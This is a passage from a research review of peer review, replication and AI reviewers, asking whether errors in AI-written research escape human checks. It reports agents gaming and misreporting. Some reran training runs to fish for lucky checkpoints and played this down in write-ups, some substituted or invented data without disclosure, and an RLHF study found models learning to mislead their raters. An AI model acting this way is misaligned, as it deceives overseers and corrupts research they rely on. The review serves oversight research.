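The same work includes a reanalysis of the SCORE results, using methods that combine each original study with its replication and correct for bias in the original. The combined effects were much closer to those in the replications than to those in the originals. Depending on the method, 59% to 81% of the pairs still showed evidence of some effect, so many of the findings that failed may be real but much weaker than originally reported. This is more encouraging than the 49% for a reader who only wants to know whether an effect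 exists, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether the effect is large enough to rely on.

Conditions may also have changed between the two studies. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama to test a claim about political behaviour. Researchers repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on why Obama mattered to the original test. If they choose wrongly, the replication tests a different claim. Researchers repeating a study can also make ordinary mistakes.

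Even when the original finding is false, the cause may be a fluke or a coding error that no reviewer could have seen. But reviewers can catch some warning signs. Fifty audits of *Psychological Science* articles involved a preregistered study, meaning one whose plan was published in advance, and 42 of them found a departure from the plan. In 17 of those 42 cases, the article disclosed none of the departures. A reviewer could have discovered this by comparing the article with the plan.

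Replication can also miss errors that a good reviewer would catch. If the original study used a badly chosen measure or did not rule out an alternative explanation, a faithful copy will have the same flaw and may well give the same result. The paper would then count as successfully replicated, even though a reviewer who objected to its design would be right.

For these reasons nobody can convert the 49% into a detection rate like the 30% from the planted-error experiments. Readers can use it to judge how much confidence to place in a single positive finding that has passed review in these fields. Tyner and colleagues argue that the real problem is "overconfidence", and that a low replication rate is not a problem in itself because exploratory research is bound to produce false leads.

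### Predicting which findings will hold up

Experts seem to know roughly how unreliable their literature is, and they can often tell which studies will replicate. Psychologists surveyed for Clearer Thinking's *Three Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals* (2026) predicted that 55% of recent studies in top journals would replicate.

SCORE tested two ways of collecting such predictions. In the repliCATS project, small groups held structured discussions of a claim and estimated the chance that it would replicate. In Replication Markets, people traded on the outcomes, so that prices reflected their combined opinion. By the best-performing measure for each method, repliCATS predictions were right 76% of the time and market predictions 78%. Since about half of the claims replicated, guessing would have been right about half the time. The figures slightly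 overstate accuracy, because the best measure could only be identified after the results were in.

Machines have been less consistent. SCORE also commissioned three automated systems, and none could reliably predict which claims would replicate. The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition in 2025 and 2026, whose results Tyner describes in *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. For each claim, a team's model gave a probability of successful replication. The organisers judged the models by their Brier score, which is the average of

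(predicted probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A model that gives a claim an 80% chance scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it fails. A model that knows nothing and always answers 50% scores 0.25, so a useful model has to do better than that.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
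| Claims with a known outcome | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths of claims | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

In the second round, 78% of the claims that the models rated highest replicated, compared with 33% of those they rated lowest. In the third, which used research on health behaviour, the figures were 61% and 29%. The models could still separate strong claims from weak ones in that round, but the claims they rated highest replicated much less often than predicted. The table uses each team's best model, chosen after the outcomes were known, and the last round had few claims. Automated predictions are now informative, but their accuracy varies too much between sets of claims to rely on them alone.

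The human results are more relevant to peer review because every one of these papers had already passed it, yet other people could still predict with some success which findings would replicate. Suppose that 50 of 100 published findings would replicate, and that forecasters correctly identify 76% of those that would and 76% of those that wouldn't. They would endorse 38 findings that replicate and 12 that don't. A reader who relied only on the endorsed findings would see 24% of them fail to replicate, compared with 50% of the full set, but would also miss 12 sound results.

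Ordinary review makes little use of this knowledge, perhaps because hardly anybody asks reviewers for it. For instance, none of the four scores that NeurIPS reviewers give is an estimate of the chance that a paper's main result would replicate. The forecasters had a single, well-defined question, much like the beginners who outperformed journal reviewers with the COBPeer checklist. Their forecasts were also pooled, whereas most journal reviewers work alone. It is unclear how much each difference matters, since nobody seems to have asked a paper's own reviewers for a forecast and compared it with the outcome.

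A journal or an AI developer could easily start asking forecasters now how likely a result is to replicate, but this would not replace the search for errors. Forecasters probably rely on general warning signs, such as a small sample or a surprising claim, and a paper with neither can still contain a broken proof. They also can't learn which signs to trust unless researchers have repeated enough studies in the field to show them when they were wrong.

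## Whether errors in AI-produced research are harder to catch

The detection rates for human reviewers all come from papers that people wrote. Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to do worse on AI-produced research, even without deliberate sabotage, which is a separate problem. They argue that training rewards agents for work that looks right to people, that agents' mistakes may not resemble human ones, that papers by the same model may share faults, and that some arguments may be too hard for people to follow. They also worry that the volume of work will leave less time for each paper. The few AI-written papers that have had careful human review give a first indication of how justified these worries are.

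### AI-written papers at conferences

The best-known case comes from "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR 2025 workshop that welcomes negative results. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, also published in *Nature*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe The AI Scientist, a system that uses existing language models to come up with an idea, run the experiments and write the paper. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three papers the system had written. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The other two scored too low to be accepted.

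This was a low bar, because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. At that rate, at least one of three typical papers would be accepted about 97% of the time. The information scientist Jodi Schneider said in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready* that a mediocre graduate student could do as well. The researchers also helped by picking three of about forty ideas, running each several times and submitting the best manuscript from each set, according to an earlier account, *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025).

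The team then inspected the accepted paper and its code. The paper tested a penalty meant to help a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts, and reported that it did not help. Readers could easily think the penalty acted on the network's hidden states, its running memory of what it has read, but the code applied it to the representations of the input symbols. One caption gave a wrong interpretation of a graph, and another graph contradicted a claim in the text. The code also showed an overlap of about 57% between the training and test data, so the network may have seen many of the test questions during training.

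The workshop's reviewers mainly asked for a better explanation of the idea, other types of network and more realistic tasks. One published review describes the penalty as acting on the hidden state, the misreading the team feared. No reviewer could have seen the overlap without the code, but the problems with the graphs were visible in the paper. The case shows that AI-written work can pass review with serious faults. It doesn't show that those faults are harder to see, because reviewers miss such things in human papers too.

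A larger collection comes from Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025 that required an AI system as first author. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that three AI reviewers read all 253 complete submissions. Human experts read only the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48. Only about 44% of the submissions had no suspicious references when software searched the web for every cited work. Authors also complained that the models produced faulty code and claims stronger than the evidence supported.

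Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro called one paper "technically flawless", while a human expert suspected unfinished experiments or cherry-picked results. Papers that relied almost entirely on AI at every stage made up 23% of submissions to the conference but 15% of acceptances. The detection rate is unknown because nobody audited the papers for errors that the reviewers had missed.

Accepted papers also give too favourable a picture of what agents produce. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have agents write a machine-learning paper on their own. Three failed before producing a finished paper, and the fourth produced a paper that Agents4Science accepted.

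### Work that wins approval

Review changes which errors remain in a body of research. Suppose agents write 100 papers, of which 40 are sound, 30 have a visible flaw that reviewers catch 80% of the time, and 30 have a hidden flaw that reviewers catch 10% of the time. If reviewers never reject a sound paper, they pass 73 papers, of which 33 are flawed. Six of the flawed papers have a visible flaw and 27 have a hidden one. Review reduces the share of papers that are flawed from 60% to 45%, but raises the share of flaws that are hidden from half to about four fifths.

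The same would happen with human papers, but a developer can train the next agents on whatever passed, and so shape them far more directly than a journal can shape its authors. Suppose the new agents produce the three types of paper in the same proportions as the 73 that passed, and the reviewers are exactly as good as before.

| | First 100 papers | Next 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 40 | 55 |
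| Visible flaw | 30 | 8 |
| Hidden flaw | 30 | 37 |
| Flawed papers that reviewers catch | 45% | 23% |
| Papers that pass | 73 | 90 |
| Flawed share of the papers that pass | 45% | 39% |

The new papers are better on average, but the detection rate has halved because training has removed most of the errors that reviewers were good at catching. A developer who assumed that the rate measured on the first batch still held would be too confident in the second.

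More rounds of training would slowly make even the hidden flaws rarer, since reviewers catch a few of them and pass every sound paper. But real reviewers also reject sound work. If they rejected more than 10% of the sound papers in this example, papers with a hidden flaw would pass more often than sound ones and become more common relative to them with each round. This could easily happen in practice. In the COBPeer study, for instance, journal reviewers raised concerns slightly more often about complete reporting than about incomplete reporting.

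Experiments on simpler tasks show that training a model for human approval can make people worse at judging its answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. On a question-answering task, training increased people's approval of the answers but not their accuracy. The share of answers that people judged wrongly rose from 43% to 59% with one training signal and from 41% to 48% with a more general one. People also became more likely to be completely confident in a wrong answer. The models are now old, and judging an answer to a question is a much smaller task than reviewing a paper.

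More recent agents have overstated their results in actual research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had never seen. Each model could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch AI allowed for its slower training and excluded improvements that broke the rules of the task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement.

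Both models reran almost identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. If a useless method's scores follow a bell curve centred on the baseline, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above it. A reader who sees only that score may mistake it for progress. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and for some of the results, and Sol did not mention them at all in its own. Owen and Bye could not tell whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, but it would be equally hard for a reviewer to spot in each case.

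Agents do not always inflate their findings. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing time for experiments. The team read the agents' code and logs and found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. The agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims when the experiments failed. They may have been more careful because they knew their work would be judged and had instructions to get repeated critical reviews.

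Human researchers also compete for approval, and the very high share of significant results in the SCORE papers suggests that this affects what they report. The difference between human researchers and AI agents is therefore one of degree. It will be largest when developers train agents on reviewers' opinions of whole papers, and smaller when agents learn mainly from tests that a program can score.

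### Unfamiliar mistakes

Reviewers know from experience where people tend to go wrong, but agents may make mistakes in other places. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can tell from the file name that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check the file names.

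Some mistakes like this have already occurred. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested The AI Scientist-v2 and another research system, Agent Laboratory, on an invented task of sorting strings of coloured shapes into two groups by a hidden rule. They randomly mislabelled a fifth or nearly a third of the test examples, so a method that learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist-v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. In these runs it had used only part of the data it was told to use or had made up its own, and the resulting papers did not always mention this.

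When Luo and colleagues gave Agent Laboratory two suitable measures of success, the order of the measures in the instructions affected which ones it reported. When one particular measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs. When the other came first, it usually reported both. A reviewer who suspects human authors of choosing a flattering measure would look for a motive, but there was no motive behind this pattern.

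The faults in the two papers from Kirgis and colleagues were much more ordinary. Researchers who had written the original studies graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They objected to hand-picked examples, small or artificial datasets, and conclusions that went far beyond the experiments, all mistakes that human authors also make. One agent had tried a handful of signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". An AI reviewer that the agent had consulted raised the same objection.

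But these reviewers had unusual advantages. They had spent months on the same question, and they knew that an AI system had written the paper, which may have made them more critical. An ordinary reviewer with three hours might have missed some of the faults. The study also covers only two questions, and nobody planted or counted errors, so it shows that experts can recognise bad AI research but not how many of its errors they find.

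*Science or Slop?* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) matched 390 AI-generated papers with human ones on similar problems and measured six signs of weak reasoning or organisation, such as tables that no other section mentions, repeated passages, and citations that the text never relates to other work. The combined measure identified the AI paper in 86% of pairs, so AI papers have distinctive faults. ICLR reviewers also gave lower scores, including for soundness, to human-written papers with more of these faults, which suggests that reviewers notice the faults or others that go with them.

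The gap between the two groups may partly reflect quality, since all the human papers had been accepted at leading venues and most of the AI papers had not. A table that the text never refers to is also a different kind of fault from a wrong result. Still, the study shows that a paper can do better on a check without becoming more sound. When Oh and colleagues asked a model to revise papers using the definitions of these faults, it removed a repeated sentence and four citations from one paper, and filled another's conclusion with pointers to three sections, three tables and two figures. These revisions reduced the measured faults but did not improve the reasoning.

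Together, these studies suggest that agents make familiar mistakes in judgement and less familiar ones in carrying out the work. Reviewers can check the text for the familiar mistakes, but the others are mostly in the code and data, which reviewers seldom open.

### Faults that many papers share

Papers by copies of one model may agree because they contain the same mistake. Suppose that ten papers support a safety claim and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If the only possible error is in an assumption that all ten share, the chance is one in ten.

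Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. In Epoch AI's test, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models both reran experiments to benefit from luck and then played down having done so. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, nearly all the same weaknesses appeared, including undersized experiments and the lack of an original contribution. The difficulty of the tasks may explain these similarities, and human beginners might have failed in the same ways.

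The errors that different AI models overlook also seem to overlap only partly. In Litvak's psychology test, the best AI system found 71 of 100 planted errors, while all the systems together found 93. The test did not cover errors that the models make themselves.

Shared faults also have an advantage for reviewers, because once someone discovers that a model tends to replace the dataset it was given, a developer can search every paper by that model for the same problem. Human authors' mistakes are more scattered, so finding one is less help in finding others. The danger is greatest before anyone has found the fault, and a developer could reduce it by examining a small sample of papers in great depth.

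A shared fault could be especially damaging if agents design the measures that other agents try to improve. People currently invent most measures of alignment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a hidden flaw in a measure an agent invented would affect every later study that used it. Reviewers of those studies might check each experiment carefully and never question the measure.

### Arguments beyond human readers

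Bowkis and colleagues also expect that solutions for systems much more capable than people may depend on concepts or patterns that people cannot grasp. Reviewers could not then find the errors by reading, however many reviewers there were. This is a prediction about future research, and today's AI-written papers offer little evidence either way.

Those papers are also sometimes hard to read because they are poorly written. Kirgis and colleagues found the agents' first versions so obscure that they asked for a rewrite, and the graders still struggled. One complained that heavy hedging often hid "what was actually done and found". Poor writing makes errors harder to find, but an editor can send the paper back, and better models may write more clearly.

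OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, so mathematics may be the first field to produce many arguments that few people can follow. But mathematicians can have a computer check a formal proof. Most arguments about how a future AI system will behave can't be checked this way. The strict rule of discarding whatever people cannot evaluate will be harder to apply when an argument supports releasing a valuable product.

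Researchers could study the problem now by using people with less expertise as stand-ins for specialists. Bowkis and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that specialists can judge reliably and non-specialists cannot, then testing which forms of help bring the non-specialists closer to the right answer. Help that works for them might also work for specialists who face research beyond their own level. But non-specialists could learn the concepts in a specialist's argument, while people may not be able to learn the concepts a much more capable AI system uses.

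### Why AI work could be easier to check

A human research project leaves an incomplete record. People forget why they dropped an experiment, and SCORE researchers could get the original data for only about a quarter of the papers they examined. An AI agent works on a computer, which can save every command, result and change of plan. The agent can also supply the code, repeat the experiment with different random numbers, or try another analysis with little effort.

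Some developers of research agents already publish such records. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five papers that agents produced without research input from people, and releases the plans, event logs, claims, reviews and code for each, with instructions for obtaining any outside data. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also wrote a single script to reproduce all of a paper's results, although it was in a sprawling collection of folders.

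Luo and colleagues measured how much such records help. They collected AI research projects with and without four faults: choosing an easy benchmark, letting test data leak into training, choosing a misleading measure, and reporting whichever experiment did best on the test data. They used 200 examples for each fault, half of them flawed, and had inserted some of the faults themselves. An AI checker based on Gemini 2.5 Flash then looked for each fault.

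| | Paper only | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 47% | 78% |
| False-positive rate | 44% | 30% |

With only the paper, the checker did little better than guessing. If 20 of 100 papers had one of these faults, it would find about 9 of them and wrongly flag 35 of the 80 sound papers. The checker was much more useful when it also had the logs and code, although it still raised many false alarms. It would then find about 16 of the 20 faulty papers and wrongly flag 24 sound ones.

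The reporting fault is hard to detect without a record of the system's work. Luo and colleagues had The AI Scientist-v2 choose among five experiments and altered the test results so that the experiment that had looked worst in development had the best test score. The system chose that experiment 49% of the time, but never chose it when the test scores matched the development results. A paper that reports only the chosen experiment looks normal, but the log contains the other four. Epoch AI discovered the repeated training runs from the agents' transcripts, and the team behind The AI Scientist found the overlapping data in its code.

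Reviewers can also question an agent for as long as they like, whereas a human author usually answers reviews once or twice and may resent further questions. However, training for approval could affect an agent's answers as much as its papers, so reviewers should ask for something they can check, such as the file behind a number or a new run of the experiment. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases where a helper agent invented or misreported results. The coordinating agent, which was told to double-check the helpers' work, caught all five before they reached the final paper.

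A complete log probably makes errors in carrying out research easier to catch in AI work than in human work, if somebody examines it. It helps much less with errors of judgement. For example, a log can show that an agent ran an honesty test exactly as described, but not whether the result is any evidence of how a more capable model will behave.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have directly compared how well people catch errors in human and AI research. An experiment would need to give the same reviewers a mix of human and AI papers with known flaws, without telling them who wrote which. The papers would need to match in topic, type of study and seriousness of the flaws, since otherwise a difference in detection might only mean that one group had worse papers. Some papers should be sound, to measure false alarms as well.

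Planting the same errors in both groups of papers would be the simplest method, but it would test only whether AI prose hides human mistakes. To test whether agents' own mistakes are harder to see, the experimenters would need errors that arose naturally, which they could find by auditing each paper's code and data and repeating the experiments. An editor might have to rewrite all the papers in one style, without correcting anything, because reviewers could otherwise guess the author from the prose. Giving half of the reviewers the code and logs as well would test the claim that AI work is easier to check.

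The experiment could be kept to a practical size. If each flawed paper had one known error and reviewers caught 30% of the human errors and 20% of the AI ones, about 300 reviews of flawed papers from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. About 600 people agreed to take part in the *BMJ* training trial, and each reviewed up to three papers. In alignment research, it would be harder to find enough qualified reviewers and to agree on which papers are wrong. The experiment would also leave out any error that the auditors had missed, which is the kind that worries Bowkis and colleagues most.

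## Whether AI reviewers and proof checkers can find what people miss

The best AI reviewers now find most of the errors that researchers plant in recent papers, at least when the errors are slips or contradictions that a careful reader could spot in the text. They are less reliable at finding faults in reasoning, and different AI reviewers often make the same points. Proof checkers are far more reliable than people or language models, but they work only on mathematics written in a formal language.

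### The first planted-error tests for machines

One early test, which appeared as a preprint in August 2025, was discouraging. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) used a language model to break the reasoning in 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing. For example, it changed a claim of beating certain earlier methods to one of beating "all existing models", or lowered a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807 without changing the conclusions. Control copies of the papers had only harmless changes, such as British spelling in place of American.

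Twelve automated systems reviewed papers in their original form and in altered versions, some with broken reasoning and others with harmless edits. Broken reasoning should have led to more comments about soundness, fewer positive remarks or a lower score, but it did not change any system's reviews significantly more than the harmless edits did.

The models in that test are now old; the strongest included GPT-4.1. Dycke and Gurevych also measured only the average effect on a review, so a system could have noticed a few of the flaws without affecting the result. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) later used 115 of the same papers and counted how often a review mentioned the planted flaw. The paper's own system mentioned 27% of the flaws, and the best of the other systems mentioned 21%. Some of the flaws that the paper's system left out of its final reviews were in its working notes.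 Human reviewers also leave out some of what they notice, so AI reviewers may need the same prompting to list everything.

Models do better when asked to look for errors than when asked to write a general review. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, November 2025) tested models' ability to find errors in 713 altered copies of papers accepted at ICML 2025, each with one planted error that undermines a key claim. A model could list up to ten suspect passages, with the most serious first. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, listing the planted error 39.1% of the time but ranking it first only 9.0% of the time. It listed between eight and nine passages per paper on average, so a person would have had to check about 22 passages for each planted error found, although some of the others may have been real problems too.

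Xi and colleagues designed the test to be hard. After a model planted an error, they asked a fresh copy of the same model to find it, and discarded the error if the copy succeeded. Only 39% of the errors from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% of those from GPT-5 remained after this step and the other filters. The 39.1% detection rate therefore applies to errors that an AI reviewer had already missed once.

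Two months later, Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) reported higher rates for the same model in *PaperAudit-Bench*. They planted more than ten errors per paper and tested several models on 46 NeurIPS papers. GPT-5 found 51.4% of the errors in a single pass and 62% when it checked each paper section by section with a shared memory of the whole paper. All the models were worse at noticing exaggerated claims than explicit inconsistencies or logical flaws in the method.

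GPT-5 also found 60% of the planted errors in the test by Bianchi and colleagues. One model's detection rate can thus vary by more than 20 percentage points depending on which errors the researchers plant and how they ask the model to find them. Scores have risen quickly since 2025, but nobody seems to have run the old and new models on the same test, so it is unclear how much of the rise is due to better models.

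A weak model can produce a review that looks respectable. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) tested two models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 145 errors in papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Each error contradicted something else in the paper, and a person had confirmed that a reviewer could detect it. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when also told to check the claims against the tables and figures. They gave clearly rejected papers average scores of 7 or more out of 10, compared with 3.4 from human reviewers. When the models received only the text of a paper, half of their reviews still described its figures.

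### Four types of error in two fields

The most informative test so far is *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, from November 2026, because it also measured false alarms. The researchers took 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all newer than the training data of the models under test. They made four copies of each paper. One copy stayed clean, and each of the other three received four planted errors, one in each of these categories:

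- citations, such as a reversed account of what an earlier paper concluded
- numbers, such as percentages that add up to more than 100
- mathematics, such as a plus sign changed to a minus
- general issues, such as a method that does not match the reported results.

Every paper but one contained each type of error once at each of three levels of severity: subtle, clear and blatant. The exception, an astrophysics paper, had too few equations for all of its errors, so the total was 357 instead of 360.

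The team tested three general-purpose models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with two sets of instructions. One was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the other explained what to check and how in nearly 6,000 words. The team also tested its own system, Skepthical, which combines models from all three companies with software that runs calculations and retrieves cited papers. All three companies have since released newer models.

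| | Detection rate, astrophysics | Detection rate, machine learning | False flags, astrophysics | False flags, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short instructions | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short instructions | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
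| GPT-5.5, short instructions | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |

The best systems also found more than half of the subtle errors. Two smaller models that other researchers trained specifically to review or audit papers found fewer than 3% of the errors in either field.

The choice of model changed scores by about 50 percentage points with the short instructions. The long instructions helped the weaker models most. Much of the gain came from naming the four types of error, because a version of only 471 words achieved most of it, though with more false alarms in astrophysics. Specific questions helped the COBPeer beginners in the same way. The best scores therefore come from systems that were told what kinds of error to expect, and a developer checking a new kind of research may not be able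 to list them.

Citation errors were the hardest to find. In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 46.7% of them and no other system caught more than 26.7%. Skepthical has to retrieve and read the cited papers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could have retrieved them but never did. In machine learning, several systems caught 53–60%. This was partly because more of the errors were obvious to anyone who knew the field, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, and partly because the models seem to know that literature better. An AI reviewer may therefore be worst at checking citations in a new or obscure field, where a human editor would also struggle.

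The false-flag percentages in the table, which are below 10% for most systems, are shares of the objections raised about the clean copies, not shares of papers. With the long instructions, GPT-5.5 raised 69 objections to the 15 clean machine-learning papers, and 9 of the objections (13%) were clearly false. If each of those concerned a different paper, GPT-5.5 raised a false objection to 9 of the 15 papers (60%). The same calculation for Skepthical gives at most 4 of 15. The other objections were not all sound either, because the judges could also call an objection ambiguous.

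Objections to the mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. An AI reviewer's complaint about a proof in a machine-learning paper is therefore more likely to be wrong than right, at least with these models.

AI models also did most of the judging. For one paper, a team member independently decided whether each review had found each error, and agreed with the AI judges in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the AI judges credited a review with finding an error and the person did not. The detection rates may therefore be slightly too high, but not by enough to change the overall conclusions.

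A single pass with the long instructions cost about $0.55 and took two minutes, and Skepthical cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes. At these prices, a developer could run several systems on every paper. How much that helps depends on whether the systems miss the same errors. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 80% of the numerical errors and Claude Code 91%, and there was almost no relationship between the errors each one missed. Two independent systems with those rates would together find about 98%. For most other pairs of systems and types of error, the missed errors overlapped more, so adding a second system would help less.

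### AI and human reviews of the same papers

Planted errors cannot show whether a reviewer raises the problems that matter most in a real manuscript. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, published in May 2026, comes closer to showing this. For the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers, nearly all from *Nature Communications*. The criticisms came from the journals' original reviewers and from three AI reviewers based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The AI reviewers were given a pre-review version of each manuscript and could also read any supplementary files and code.

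The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, how significant it was on a three-level scale, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A criticism counted as fully positive if it was correct, had enough evidence and was rated at the highest level of significance. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on this composite measure, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer whom the scientists rated best on each paper and 36.2% for the one they rated worst. The other two AI reviewers scored 53.1% and 50.2%, too close to the best human reviewer's score to tell apart.

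However, the scientists judged 92% of the best human reviewer's criticisms correct, compared with 86% for GPT-5.2 and 82% for Gemini. The AI reviewers scored better overall because more of their correct criticisms were important. Part of that advantage may come from the rules, which limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms. Human reviewers averaged nearly nine and may have included small points that were useful to the authors but lowered the reviewers' scores.

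The composite score is the share of a reviewer's comments that are good, so it also can't be read as a detection rate. A reviewer who finds a paper's one fatal flaw and adds four suggestions about wording scores 20%, while one who misses the flaw but makes a single good point scores 100%.

The study also found that a single AI reviewer raised 27% of the criticisms in a human reviewer's report, while another human reviewer raised 26%. By this measure, an AI reviewer in early 2026 was about as good a second reader as another person.

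The AI reviewers also raised points that no human reviewer had, which made up 26% of their criticisms. The scientists judged 82% of these new points correct and 48% fully positive. About one in eight AI criticisms was therefore both new and fully positive, or roughly one such criticism for every two AI reviews.

Adding more AI reviewers helped less than adding the same number of independent ones would have. Criticisms from two AI reviewers of the same paper, compared one pair at a time, make the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The gap is partly due to human reviews being longer, which produces many more unrelated pairs. But the combined results also suggest that AI reviewers overlap. Three AI reviewers together raised 46% of a human reviewer's criticisms, when they would have raised 61% if each had independently had a 27% chance of raising any given criticism.

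The scientists' comments revealed 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common was ignorance of what is normal in a specialised field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The scientist replied that researchers at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, keep such material internally and are not expected to release it. Other AI criticisms made unreasonable demands or said that something was missing when it was there. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias in climate models, although the paper included an equation and several lines of text on the correction.

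The AI reviewers did best on laborious checks: questioning statistical assumptions, comparing sections of a paper and reading the code. In one physics paper, GPT-5.2 compared an equation with the code and found that readers could not tell which of two versions of the method the paper used. The scientist who assessed this criticism was impressed and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes too long.

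Newer models have not clearly improved on this kind of review. The team used the ratings to build an automated test of how many of the best human criticisms a reviewer can reproduce. Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced 39%, compared with 38% for Opus 4.5, while GPT-5.4 reproduced 27%, down from 32% for GPT-5.2. The limit of five criticisms lowered the models' scores. When GPT-5.4 could make up to 15, it reproduced 42%, and the AI judges still rated about 95% of its criticisms fully positive.

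### Why machines' scores can't be set against the human 30%

A machine's detection rate of 70% or 80% does not show that it is more than twice as good as a human reviewer who reports 30% of major errors, because the two kinds of experiment are too different to compare this way.

The human trials mostly tested reviewers on flaws of design and interpretation, such as biased randomisation. To catch these, a reviewer has to know how such a study should work and notice that this one does not. The planted errors in the machine tests are mostly local and objective, so that a program or another model can check whether a reviewer found them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* deliberately leaves out missing controls, inadequate experiments and questions of interpretation. A model can find a number in the abstract that doesn't match a table without being able to judge whether the experiment was worth doing.

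The tasks also differed. The medical reviewers wrote ordinary reports and had to judge the paper's importance and presentation as well, whereas many of the machines had instructions to look only for errors. The COBPeer beginners' 86% might be a fairer human comparison, although the beginners looked mainly for gaps in reporting.

Planted errors can also contain signs that real mistakes would not. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, built a test with 1,164 contradictions written by a language model, and asked people to read 50 of them in context. The readers judged that 34% of these did not fit well with the neighbouring sentences. An AI reviewer might find such a contradiction by first noticing the awkward passage. The medical experimenters wrote their errors by hand, and nobody has measured whether those were harder to notice.

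Most of these differences make the machines' task easier. The evidence on faulty reasoning and exaggerated claims also suggests that they would catch well under 80% of design flaws, but it comes mainly from older models. They could still catch more than 30%, and in the *Nature Communications* comparison AI reviewers did about as well as people at finding what another person had found.

No published experiment seems to have given people and current models the same papers with the same planted errors. The closest studies are the comparison of *Nature Communications* reviews and the study of 72 student data-analysis projects, in which the human reviewers were other students. Researchers could run a cheap experiment by giving current models the altered papers from the *BMJ* training trial and counting the major errors they report in an ordinary review. The original articles may be in the models'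 training data, so the researchers would also need some new papers with comparable flaws.

Which comparison is right matters a great deal for alignment research. Like other research, it will contain wrong numbers and code that doesn't match the paper, and AI reviewers can already find many of these errors. Whether a test on a small model is evidence about a larger one is closer to a question of study design, and nobody has measured well how AI reviewers handle those.

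### AI reviews at conferences

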